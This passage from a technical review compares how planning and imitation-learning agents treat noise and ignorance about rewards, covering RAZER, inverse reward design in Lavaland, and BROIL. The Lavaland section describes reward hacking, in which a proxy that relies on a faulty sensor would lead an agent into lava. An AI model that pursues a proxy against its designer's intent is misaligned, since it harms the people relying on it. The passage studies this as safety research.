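No experiment has tested either explanation directly. The machines differed in their noise, but also in the number of records, the size of the state and how the earlier controller explored. A more direct experiment would keep the turbine and change only the records, by leaving out the turbulent conditions. Those conditions would then be unfamiliar as well as noisy, and β alone should make the agent avoid them.

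### Choosing what to learn

Depeweg and colleagues also tested the split on three regression problems, in which a program learns to predict an output from an input. The program chose where to request new data, so it looked for uncertainty instead of avoiding it. The issue is similar, because a program that cannot tell ignorance from noise will waste requests on inputs whose outputs are merely noisy.

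In the first problem, the noise varied with the input, and the starting data lay in three separate clusters. In the second, the output followed one of two curves with equal probability, and the data thinned out towards one end. The third, the wet-chicken problem, simulated a canoeist on a river trying to get as close as possible to a waterfall without going over. In each of 150 rounds, the program chose 5 new points out of 50 and retrained its network from scratch. The scores below are average log-likelihoods on separate test data. They measure how much probability the final network assigned to the actual outcomes, so higher is better.

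| Problem | Seeking epistemic uncertainty | Seeking total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 | −1.92 |
| Two curves (bimodal) | −2.04 | −2.06 |
| River | 1.18 | 0.57 |

In the bimodal problem, the difference is within the margin of error. According to Depeweg and colleagues, this is because epistemic and total uncertainty were both highest where data were sparse, so the program chose much the same points using either measure.

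In the river experiment, epistemic uncertainty depended on more than the amount of data. It was highest in the corner next to the waterfall, although the records were scarcest in a different corner. A canoeist who goes over the waterfall starts again at the beginning, and this sudden jump takes more data to learn than the ordinary drift elsewhere.

### RAZER: avoiding noise and seeking ignorance

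In *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues also weighted the two kinds of uncertainty separately, but with opposite signs. Their planner, RAZER, penalises aleatoric uncertainty and rewards epistemic uncertainty.

RAZER extends PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a 2018 planner that also served as the baseline. PETS trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state. At every step, it generates a batch of action sequences, simulates each one many times, keeps the best and generates similar ones. After a few rounds, it carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. PETS is neutral, since it ranks the sequences by average cost alone. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, describes more recent planners that treat the two kinds of uncertainty in much the same way, averaging over chance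 and using disagreement within an ensemble as the sign of ignorance.

RAZER ranks the sequences by

average cost + a × Σₜ √(noise at step t) − e × Σₜ √(disagreement at step t)

where a and e are the two weights. The noise is the variance that the networks themselves predict, averaged over the simulated runs. To measure disagreement, each network also makes a forecast without noise, and RAZER compares these forecasts. An earlier planner in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) separated the two by keeping one network throughout each simulated run, much as Depeweg and colleagues fixed the weights, although ensemble variance does not separate them completely.

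RAZER's terms measure uncertainty about the next state, whereas the penalty of Depeweg and colleagues measures uncertainty about cost. RAZER therefore avoids noise even where it is harmless. Vlastelica and colleagues concede that this is the most questionable part of the design, but argue that noisy states are usually hard to control and that a measure based on cost would become useless if the task changed.

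#### Three bridges

Vlastelica and colleagues designed a test world, BridgeMaze, to show the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The agent is a cube that must cross a pool of lava from one platform to another, using one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls and is the safest route, but also the longest. The lower bridge is shorter and has no walls, so an unskilled agent can fall off. The middle bridge is the shortest, but strong sideways winds blow across it at random.

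When PETS learned this world from scratch, it found a way over the lower bridge and then hardly explored anything else. With the bonus for epistemic uncertainty, RAZER visited much more of the world. The bonus has to exclude uncertainty caused by the wind, because a planner rewarded for total uncertainty could get stuck at the middle bridge, which stays unpredictable however often the agent visits it.

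Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same well-trained model and tested them in 50 runs at each setting. PETS reached the goal in only 58% of runs because it sometimes tried the windy bridge and fell. As the weight on aleatoric uncertainty increased, RAZER's success rate rose to 96%. At still higher weights, RAZER became so cautious that it moved slowly and its reward fell. The right weight also depends on how the planner measures noise, since variance made RAZER much more cautious than entropy did.

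The result shows that aversion to chance can change an agent's route. The experiment did not test whether aversion to ignorance would also change it, because no agent had that aversion. An agent averse to ignorance, with the same well-trained model, would have had little ignorance left to avoid, so it would presumably have behaved like PETS and sometimes fallen off the middle bridge. Early in training, when only the lower bridge was familiar, it would probably have kept to it.

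#### Carrying a box

In another test, a robot arm had to move a box across a table. The shortest way was to lift the box and carry it straight to the target, but random disturbances loosened the gripper over most of the table. With the aleatoric penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only near the target, where there was no noise. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. The planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so this test involved no epistemic uncertainty.

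A simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, did have to learn its model from scratch. Vlastelica and colleagues added noise whenever the robot exceeded a certain speed. PETS accelerated into the noisy range, lost its balance and ended up slower than RAZER. As on the wind turbine, caution about noise improved the average result. Vlastelica and colleagues point to the planner's limited sampling. PETS accounts for a risk only if one of its simulated runs fails, so with few runs it often misses rare accidents. RAZER's penalty is calculated from the predicted variance, so it applies even when no simulated run fails.

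#### When ignorance deserves a bonus

RAZER and the agents of Depeweg and colleagues treat ignorance in opposite ways because they differ in their access to new data. RAZER could collect more, so visiting an unfamiliar place improved its model, but the turbine agent had a fixed set of records and could learn nothing from a mistake. *UBP2* (2026) lists earlier methods of both types, one that subtracts a penalty for epistemic uncertainty to keep plans near the data and another that adds a bonus for it to encourage exploration.

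Even RAZER does not seek ignorance where safety is at stake. It can take a list of forbidden states, such as a body height above a low ceiling, and it heavily penalises any plan whose probability of entering one exceeds a limit. That probability combines both kinds of uncertainty. Vlastelica and colleagues argue against separating them here, because a collision does the same damage whichever kind made it hard to foresee.

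### A penalty on ignorance that increased collisions

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested an epistemic penalty on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner penalised disagreement about the robot's next state. The robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes without the penalty, 30% with a penalty weight of 1, and 34% with a weight of 5.

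This happened because the models' disagreement was almost unrelated to danger. Its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative, because a moving obstacle is easy to predict once the robot has detected it. The models disagreed more in open space. By avoiding unpredictable places, the planner moved the robot towards predictable ones, including narrow gaps between obstacles. A penalty on closeness to obstacles, which the robot measured with a laser scanner, cut collisions to 1%.

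The increase is not certain. With 200 episodes per setting, a simple comparison of 26% and 34% gives a p-value of about 0.08, and Wang reports a significance test only for the epistemic penalty against a penalty based on past collisions. The planner's cost function was mostly the distance to the goal and did not include collisions, so the experiment tested whether penalising model disagreement can substitute for a danger missing from the agent's objective. Depeweg and colleagues instead penalised disagreement about cost. If collisions had been part of the cost, that penalty would have risen wherever the models disagreed about whether the robot would hit something.

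Wang limits the finding to partially observable worlds where the cost jumps, as in a collision. In smoother, fully observable worlds, penalties on disagreement produce more sensible behavior. Wang did not test a penalty on noise, so it is unknown whether aversion to chance would have kept this robot further from the obstacles.

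## Inverse reward design: avoiding terrain the designer never considered

Wang's robot had a cost function that left out collisions, and penalising disagreement about its next position did not make up for the omission. Another approach is to make the agent unsure of the reward function itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, over dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward function that works well on test maps of dirt and grass, but once in use the robot comes across lava. Because she never considered lava, her function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

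The function she wrote is the proxy reward, which may differ from the reward she intended. Inverse reward design treats the proxy as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under the intended reward. The agent can therefore learn what the designer wanted in that environment, but it stays unsure about anything that could not be tested there.

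### Why the weight on lava stays unknown

The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features. In the simplest case, the features count the cells of each terrain along the route. Let w be the intended weights, and let φ(v) be the average feature counts the robot collects on the training map when it follows proxy v. The likelihood is then

P(designer writes v | intended weights w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

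where Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over every proxy the designer could have written. The constant β measures how good the designer is at the job. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks the best one. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over w gives the agent's posterior.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. The designer can write only two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the dirt proxy. If the intended weights are 10 for the target, −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, the dirt route is worth 4 and the grass route −2. With β = 1, she would write the dirt proxy 99.8% of the time. If the weight for grass were also −1, the grass route would be worth 6, and she would write the dirt proxy only 12% of the time. Her choice is therefore about eight times as likely under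 the first set of weights as under the second.

Her choice is no evidence about lava. Neither route contains any, so the lava weight adds nothing to either total, whether it is −100 or +100. The weight therefore does not appear in the numerator or in any term of Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the proxy leaves the agent's beliefs about lava unchanged, even if the proxy gives lava a definite score.

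Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second uses the normalizing constant from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Using that constant amounts to running the proxy on the training map and treating the result as β demonstrations by an expert.

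### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make an agent careful. Because the reward is linear in the weights, a neutral agent that averages over its posterior will plan exactly as if the average weights were certain. If lava's average weight is close to that of dirt, it will cross the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a strict form of aversion to ignorance. Their planner draws a set of weights from the posterior and looks for the route with the best reward under the worst of them. It can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step:

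Whole trajectory: maximise min over samples of w·φ(trajectory)

Per step: maximise Σₜ min over samples of w·φ(state at step t)

The per-step planner is more cautious. Suppose a route crosses one cell of each of two unfamiliar terrains. One sampled reward function scores them −10 and 0, and another scores them 0 and −10. The whole-trajectory planner values the crossing at −10, while the per-step planner values it at −20, as if the designer's wishes could change between cells. If a detour scores −15, only the per-step planner takes it.

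The intended reward does not change from step to step, so the whole-trajectory version describes the robot's ignorance more accurately. Yet in a preliminary comparison, the per-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the planner has only a limited number of sampled reward functions. The per-step version needs a bad weight for each unfamiliar terrain in at least one sample, which can be a different sample for each terrain, while the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample with bad weights for all of them. For example, if each of three terrains independently has a bad weight in a fifth of the posterior, a set of 20 samples will cover all three separately about 97% of the time, but will contain a sample that is bad for all three only about 15% of the time.

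#### The need for a reference point

Adding a constant to every option's reward does not change a neutral agent's choice, but it can change a worst-case planner's choice if the constant differs between the sampled reward functions. Suppose option X is worth 10 under one sample and 4 under another, while option Y is worth 3 and 5. The worst cases are 4 and 3, so the planner picks X. Redefining the features so that Y is worth 0 under both samples subtracts 3 from both options under the first sample and 5 under the second. X is then worth 7 and −1, so the planner picks Y, even though neither the world nor the designer's preferences between the options have changed.

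The planner therefore has to compare each reward with something, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Assigning zero reward to the initial state makes the robot tend to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. Assigning it to the average features from training makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that in training. The third method compares each route with the other routes available under the same reward function. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation. The agent's caution thus depends on the reference point as well as on the worst case.

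### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid in which the robot can move in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, and cells of the same terrain tended to cluster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared agents that combined inverse reward design and worst-case planning with a literal agent, which planned with the proxy as written. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

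In two simple versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain directly, and the experimenters drew the proxies at random. The first tested for side effects, meaning harm that the designer forgot to penalise. The robot's lava feature was always zero in training.

The second version tested for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target, and the sensors always agreed in training. Such data can show the combined value of the two target features, but not how much each contributes. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A proxy that relied on the second sensor would lead the literal agent to the lava. The other agents were uncertain about the value of cells where the sensors disagreed, so the worst-case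 planner preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

The agents using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal agent in both versions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates in a bar chart without giving the numbers.

Two harder versions removed the terrain labels. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer built the proxy from examples of dirt, grass and target only. In the raw-observations version, she fitted a linear function to predict the reward from the 50 numbers, trained to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the classifier-outputs version, she trained a classifier to sort cells into the three known terrains, then assigned the same rewards to its outputs.

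The results with raw observations were much like those of the simple versions, so the robot could avoid lava without a feature that identified it. Every method did worse with classifier outputs. The classifier could label each lava cell only as dirt, grass or target, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target, which would attract the literal agent. Inverse reward design also did worse because it had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour based on the classifier's outputs while also estimating how uncertain that reward was. The method needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a suitable linear function is unlikely to exist for a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values.

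A low rate of touching lava is also an incomplete measure of success, since a robot that never moved would score perfectly.

### Separating the aversion from the posterior

Unlike the literal agent, the Lavaland agents had a posterior over rewards and planned for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not report a neutral agent with the same posterior, so their results do not show how much the aversion contributed.

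*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a three-by-three grid. The agent inferred rewards from one expert demonstration, not from a proxy. Only one tile's reward was unknown, and the agent's prior for it had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. That tile lay on the shorter route to the goal, and the demonstration was consistent with either crossing it or going around.

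From the tile next to it, the neutral agent valued the short way at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it crossed. The averse agent subtracted two standard deviations from the unknown reward, which lowered the value of the short way to 2.7, so it went around. The penalty is proportional to the number of standard deviations subtracted, so the choice would switch at just over one. Both agents had the same posterior, so aversion to ignorance alone changed the route. Lavaland lacked this comparison, although this is a single illustrative case.

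*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) shows why the comparison matters in a more realistic simulation. Its approach to caution comes from inverse reward design, but its robots also learn from demonstrations. A person drove a simulated ground robot around a village, almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass and no mud. The robot then had to cross areas with mud. The baseline learned a single best estimate of the reward. It left mud at its starting weight of zero and gave grass −0.30, so it preferred mud to grass. The other two robots learned a posterior over the weights, one from a nearly uniform prior and the other from an informed prior that ranked the terrains. The table gives averages over five runs in each of three test scenarios.

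| Reward model | Time in mud (scenarios 1, 2, 3) | Path length (scenarios 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Posterior, informed prior | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

Avoiding mud made the path over 60% longer in the second scenario and had little effect on its length in the others.

Ellis and colleagues' robots avoided mud because the candidate weights ran from −2 to 1, which made an unknown terrain bad on average. The paper attributes the result to aversion to uncertainty, but its figures do not support this. Its rule measures the uncertainty of each terrain's weight on a scale from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty is at least 0.99, the robot uses the lowest possible weight, −2. Otherwise, it uses the average. The uncertainty for mud was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed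 one, so the robots used the average weights, −0.69 and −1.25, as a neutral agent would. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot with the uniform prior would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, and so would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

A pessimistic prior can therefore produce the same behaviour as aversion to ignorance. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to run a neutral agent with the same posterior, or give the unknown terrain a prior that makes it look acceptable on average, as Bajgar and colleagues did.

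Other work on worst-case rewards leaves the same gap. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), an agent planned for the worst reward function consistent with an expert's behaviour and completely avoided a fifth type of terrain that the expert had never encountered. The baseline gave that terrain a random reward instead of averaging over the possible rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy for the worst case among all proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward, whereas inverse reward design infers the intended reward from one proxy and its training environment.

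### What an agent averse to chance would do

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not run an aleatoric-averse agent in Lavaland. We can work out what such an agent would have done, but this would be an inference rather than an experimental result.

If an agent follows the proxy literally, the proxy gives lava a fixed score, and the robot always moves where it intends to, then every route has a single, certain return. A penalty on noise has no effect here, so the agent takes the same route it would take without the penalty, even if that route crosses lava. Random slips would not help much. If the proxy scores lava the same as dirt, slipping from one to the other does not change the reward, so the edge of a lava field looks no riskier to the agent than the middle of a dirt road. The agent would avoid lava only if lava's score varied, for instance if the classifier gave a different answer each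 time the robot looked at the same cell.

Giving this agent the posterior over rewards would not change much either. Without noise, it would plan with the average weights, as the neutral agent in Bajgar and colleagues' grid did when it crossed the unknown tile.

Adding a familiar tile with a random reward would turn Lavaland into a test of both aversions. A gravel tile, for example, could give a reward of 9 or −11 with equal probability. It would average −1, the same as dirt, and appear often enough in training for the agent to be sure of that average. Gravel would then be like the random lever, and lava like the unfamiliar one. If one shortcut led over gravel and another over lava that looked acceptable on average, the epistemic-averse agent would take the gravel and the aleatoric-averse agent would take the lava.

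The agent would need to learn about the noise from another source, because the proxy contains no information about it. In the likelihood, the designer judges a proxy by its expected reward, so she would write the same proxy for gravel worth 9 or −11 as for gravel worth a steady −1. Bajgar and colleagues point out that demonstrations have an equivalent limit, because if the expert chooses actions by their expected reward, the demonstrations carry information only about that expected reward.

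### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues criticize their own planner for avoiding unfamiliar things whether they are bad or good. A robot that keeps away from lava will also keep away from a giant pot of gold that the designer did not mention.

Planning for the worst case makes this problem severe because it ignores probability. Suppose an unfamiliar tile has a 99% chance of being worth 100 and a 1% chance of being worth −100, and that going around it is worth 0. If any of the sampled reward functions includes the bad value, the robot goes around. That happens about 10% of the time with 10 samples and 63% of the time with 100, so the robot's caution depends partly on the sample size, which the programmer may have chosen for computational reasons. CVaR over the reward posterior accounts for probability, but it too can reject a tile that is good on average.

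Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that the robot should ask the designer, and they expect such follow-up questions to be key to dealing with misspecified objectives. If an unfamiliar tile is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20 and going around it is worth 0, a cautious robot that cannot ask goes around and gets 0. A robot that asks first crosses only if the tile is good, so it gets 20 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 10 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 10. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues more generally that an agent uncertain about what a person values has an incentive to seek that person's supervision.

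However, a strict worst-case planner would never ask about the tile if asking reduces its reward. In the worst case, the answer is that the tile is lava, so the robot still has to go around and has lost reward by asking. The designer would therefore have to add a separate rule for asking or use a milder form of aversion.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combined pessimism with help from a mentor in theory. Their idealised agent maximises its expected reward in the worst of a set of world models. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can also hand control to the mentor at any step. They proved that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Over time, it also does at least about as well as the mentor,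 and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

#### Asking in batches

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested an extension of active inverse reward design. In the earlier method, the agent shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which one produces the best behaviour in a single training environment. The agent chooses the candidates so that it expects to learn as much as possible from the answer.

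Liampas's agent instead groups the environments it encounters during deployment into batches. It asks the person the same question about every environment in a batch, updates its posterior after each answer and carries that posterior over to the next batch. The answers are more informative because different environments test different parts of the reward function. The table shows how many answers the agent needed to identify the reward function on 12-by-12 grids.

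| Environments per batch | Questions per batch | Number of batches | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

With a single environment, the earlier method came close to the best possible reward after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward function. In another test, where each new batch contained features absent before, like lava in Lavaland, the batch method needed about 40 answers.

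Liampas also ran a neutral planner and several averse ones on the same posterior. Two averse planners subtracted the variance of each state's reward from its average, with a weight of 1 or 100. Two others used the worst reward at each step from 10 or 100 samples. The variance penalty with a weight of 1 gave the best balance between certainty and reward. The planner using it consistently chose routes with more certain rewards than the neutral planner's routes. In the test with new features, when the agent was still very unsure of the reward function, the variance was almost half the neutral planner's.

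Because of this caution, the averse planner earned much less true reward than the neutral one while the agent was unsure of the reward function. In one example, the planner with the strong variance penalty and the planner that used the worst of 100 samples both stayed close to the start. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and notes that an extreme penalty could even make an agent prefer an action it knows is harmful to a good one whose reward is uncertain. The gap in reward closed abruptly once the agent had nearly identified the reward function, around when the neutral planner's routes became optimal.

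A program that knew the intended reward function answered the questions in place of a human designer. It chose at random but was more likely to pick candidates that performed better. A real designer would have to judge the candidates by the routes they produce, separately for every environment in the batch.

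## Imitation learning when the demonstrator's goal is uncertain

Liampas's agent could ask a person about the reward function, but many agents have only demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Imitation learning is the problem of learning a policy from these recordings. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to copy the recorded actions, so the agent has nothing to copy in states the recordings do not cover. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the person's reward function and plans with it, which also works in new states. But many reward functions fit the same recordings, so the agent remains uncertain which one the person had in mind.

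### How demonstrations leave a posterior

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps all the candidate reward functions and gives each a probability. It assumes that the person usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If the reward function is r, the probability that the person takes action a in state s is

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ over actions b of exp(β Q(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable the person is. Multiplying these probabilities over every recorded step, and then by a prior, gives the posterior. Inverse reward design produces a posterior of the same kind, with a written proxy as the evidence instead of actions.

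Suppose a person at a junction takes a white path instead of a red one. With β = 10, the probability of this choice is 73% if the white path is worth 0.1 more, 99.3% if it is worth 0.5 more and 99.995% if it is worth 1 more. If the red path were worth 0.5 more, the probability would be below 1%. The choice therefore nearly rules out a strong liking for red but hardly distinguishes a moderate dislike of it from an intense one. This uncertainty is epistemic because the agent could reduce it by watching the person at a junction where avoiding red requires a long detour.

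### BROIL averages over chance first

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL), designed an agent that is cautious about this posterior. Let v(π, r) be the expected return of policy π if r is the person's reward function. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

λ × (E over r of v(π, r)) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR over r of v(π, r))

The agent is neutral at λ = 1 and becomes more cautious as λ falls, until at λ = 0 it maximises CVaR alone.

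BROIL applies CVaR to v(π, r), which is already an average over every way a run could turn out. A BROIL agent is therefore averse to epistemic uncertainty but indifferent to chance, like an agent using Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's epistemic objective.

That indifference allows an unusual way of hedging. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. Action A is worth 100 under the first and 0 under the second, and the reverse is true of action B. Either action alone scores 0 in its worst case. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected return is 50 under both reward functions. The toss replaces ignorance with chance, which a BROIL agent's objective does not penalize. An aleatoric-averse agent would prefer to pick either action outright.

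Averaging first also makes the best policy easier to compute. The expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so Brown and colleagues could use linear programming, a fast, standard method. They solved a 60-by-60 grid in about two minutes on a laptop. They report that an earlier method, which applied CVaR to the return itself with a known reward function, took two hours on a grid of similar size.

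#### Old machines and red cells

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a maintenance problem without demonstrations. A factory could replace a machine's parts or leave it alone. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over the costs, and CVaR covered the worst 1% of them. Leaving a machine alone was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. The neutral agent never replaced anything, since doing nothing cost less on average. As λ fell, the agent began to replace parts with some probability. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest of the four states and did so with some probability in the middle two, an example of the coin-toss hedge. It gave up a small amount of expected return for a large improvement in CVaR.

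This uncertainty is epistemic because each reward function fixes the costs permanently, unlike damage that varies by chance from one machine to the next.

The second test used one demonstration in a small grid of red and white cells whose costs were unknown. The person demonstrating walked to the exit over white cells and never visited the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. When the neutral agent started in the top right, it took that route.

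As in Lavaland, the cautious agents' behavior depended as much on the reference point as on the aversion. Brown and colleagues applied CVaR to two quantities. When the quantity was v(π, r), the agent crossed a red cell even at λ = 0, because some reward functions penalized white cells nearly as much as red ones, and under those a long detour over white would incur a large total penalty. The other quantity was the agent's margin over the demonstrator, v(π, r) minus the demonstrator's return under the same r. In this version, the agent avoided red completely at λ = 0 and became more willing to take the short cut as λ rose. A high penalty for white also lowers the demonstrator's return, so it affects the margin less than a high penalty for red, which lowers only the agent's return.

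Unlike the Lavaland experiment, this one included a neutral agent with the same posterior. Every move in the grid also succeeded, so there was no noise to avoid. In the second version, aversion to ignorance alone changed the route.

Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is neutral, and with LPAL, which plans for the worst reward function. The neutral method sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL avoided red but wandered, because it tried to match the demonstrator's visits to each colour exactly. BROIL scored better than both on expected return and on CVaR. The comparison favoured BROIL, however, because the scores were calculated from the same posterior that it optimises, not from a true reward function.

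### Larger tasks

BROIL needs known dynamics and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduced PG-BROIL, which needs neither. The agent runs its current policy several times, scores every run under each reward function r, and averages the scores for each function to estimate v(π, r). It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy does worst. With λ = 0.8 and CVaR over the worst 5%, a reward function in that tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

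In three tasks, the agent had a prior over rewards and no demonstrations:

- A cart balanced a pole on a track. Its reward was its position multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 0.2, so the left side was better on average and the middle was safest.
- A robot steered towards a goal past a grey region. Entering the region had a 70% chance of being worth 40 or 50, a 20% chance of being worth nothing, a 5% chance of being worth −40 and a 5% chance of being worth −500. The average was +5.
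- A robot arm reached for a target near a region that was worth +2 with 80% probability and −2 with 10% probability.

The policy changed in the expected direction in all three tasks. For the cart and the steering robot, CVaR improved and expected return fell as λ decreased. The steering robot went straight through the grey region at high λ, partly avoided it at 0.45, and took a longer path almost entirely around it at low values. The arm entered its risky region in fewer episodes. The printed formula for the grey region has the opposite sign from the description and would make the region slightly bad on average, but a cautious robot would have a reason to avoid it either way. The steering task also had random disturbances, but Javed and colleagues did not train an agent averse to them.

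#### Where the weight made little difference

Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect when CVaR covered at least the worst 20% of reward functions. They note that CVaR approaches the plain average as that fraction grows. This does not fully explain the result, at least for the grey region, where the worst 20% of values still average −135. An agent maximising CVaR alone should have avoided that region unless the detour greatly reduced its reward, so imperfect training may also have contributed.

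Very strong caution did not help further. In the steering task, the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR, because training became unstable when it concentrated on the tail. Replacing CVaR with an exponential criterion gave similar results, so the form of the aversion seems to have mattered less than its strength.

#### Learning from a few comparisons

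In the remaining tasks, the agents learned from pairs of demonstrations in which one was marked as better. Bayesian REX, an earlier method, turned these preferences into a posterior over reward functions. The neutral control for PG-BROIL is an agent that plans with the posterior's average reward. The table also includes GAIL, which learns to act so that a classifier cannot tell its behavior from the demonstrator's, and RAIL, a version of GAIL that is averse to bad runs.

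| Agent | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey area | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single best reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior average (neutral) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The arm task resembles Lavaland. No demonstration entered the unknown region, so its weight in the posterior could be anything from −1 to 1. The posterior mean happened to be positive, and the neutral agent often went in. PG-BROIL, with the same posterior, mostly stayed out and spent about as long at the target as the neutral agent did. Epistemic aversion should produce this difference, although each agent's results are averaged over only three training runs and the episodes varied widely.

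Surprisingly, the cautious rubbish-collecting robot did far more of the task than the neutral one. The demonstrations mostly took place on white ground, and the average reward function gave about as much reward for being there as for picking up rubbish, so the neutral agent had little reason to collect any. Some reward functions in the posterior made white ground worthless or worse, and the agent could do well under those only by collecting rubbish. The posterior had 20 samples and CVaR covered the worst 5%, so the tail was the single worst sample. Aversion to ignorance makes an agent look for behaviour that scores well under many reward functions. This does not always mean holding back, and here the behaviour happened to be what the designers wanted.

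PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 in the video game *Boxing*, where no other method scored above 2. Its average reward function rewarded landing punches but did not account for the danger of receiving them.

Javed and colleagues report that the best value of λ was 0.8 for the rubbish task and 0.3 for the boxing task. A designer who did not know the true reward could not have chosen λ by how well it worked. The results also vary between runs. In a separate comparison with GAIL, the PG-BROIL robot collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area.

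Javed and colleagues say RAIL did poorly because it is averse to chance and not to ignorance about the reward, but their experiment cannot establish this. RAIL received only the better demonstration from each pair. The rubbish robot's movements were deterministic, so apart from the random placement of new rubbish, there was little randomness for RAIL to avoid. In the arm task, RAIL did about as badly as GAIL, which has no aversion to chance.

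### Methods averse to bad runs

GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. The classifier learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to fool it, using the classifier's output as a cost. When Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, looked at the costs of 250 runs by simulated walking and hopping robots, they found that GAIL had more very bad runs than the expert it imitated. RAIL therefore minimises

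GAIL's objective + weight × (CVaR over runs of the total cost)

where CVaR covers the worst 10% of runs. There is one cost function at a time, and the tail consists of unlucky runs under it, not unfavourable reward functions. Santara and colleagues tried RAIL on five simulated control tasks and report less tail risk than with GAIL.

The expert, however, had fewer bad runs in the same simulators, so many of GAIL's must have come from what it failed to learn rather than from chance. RAIL penalises the spread of outcomes whatever its cause.

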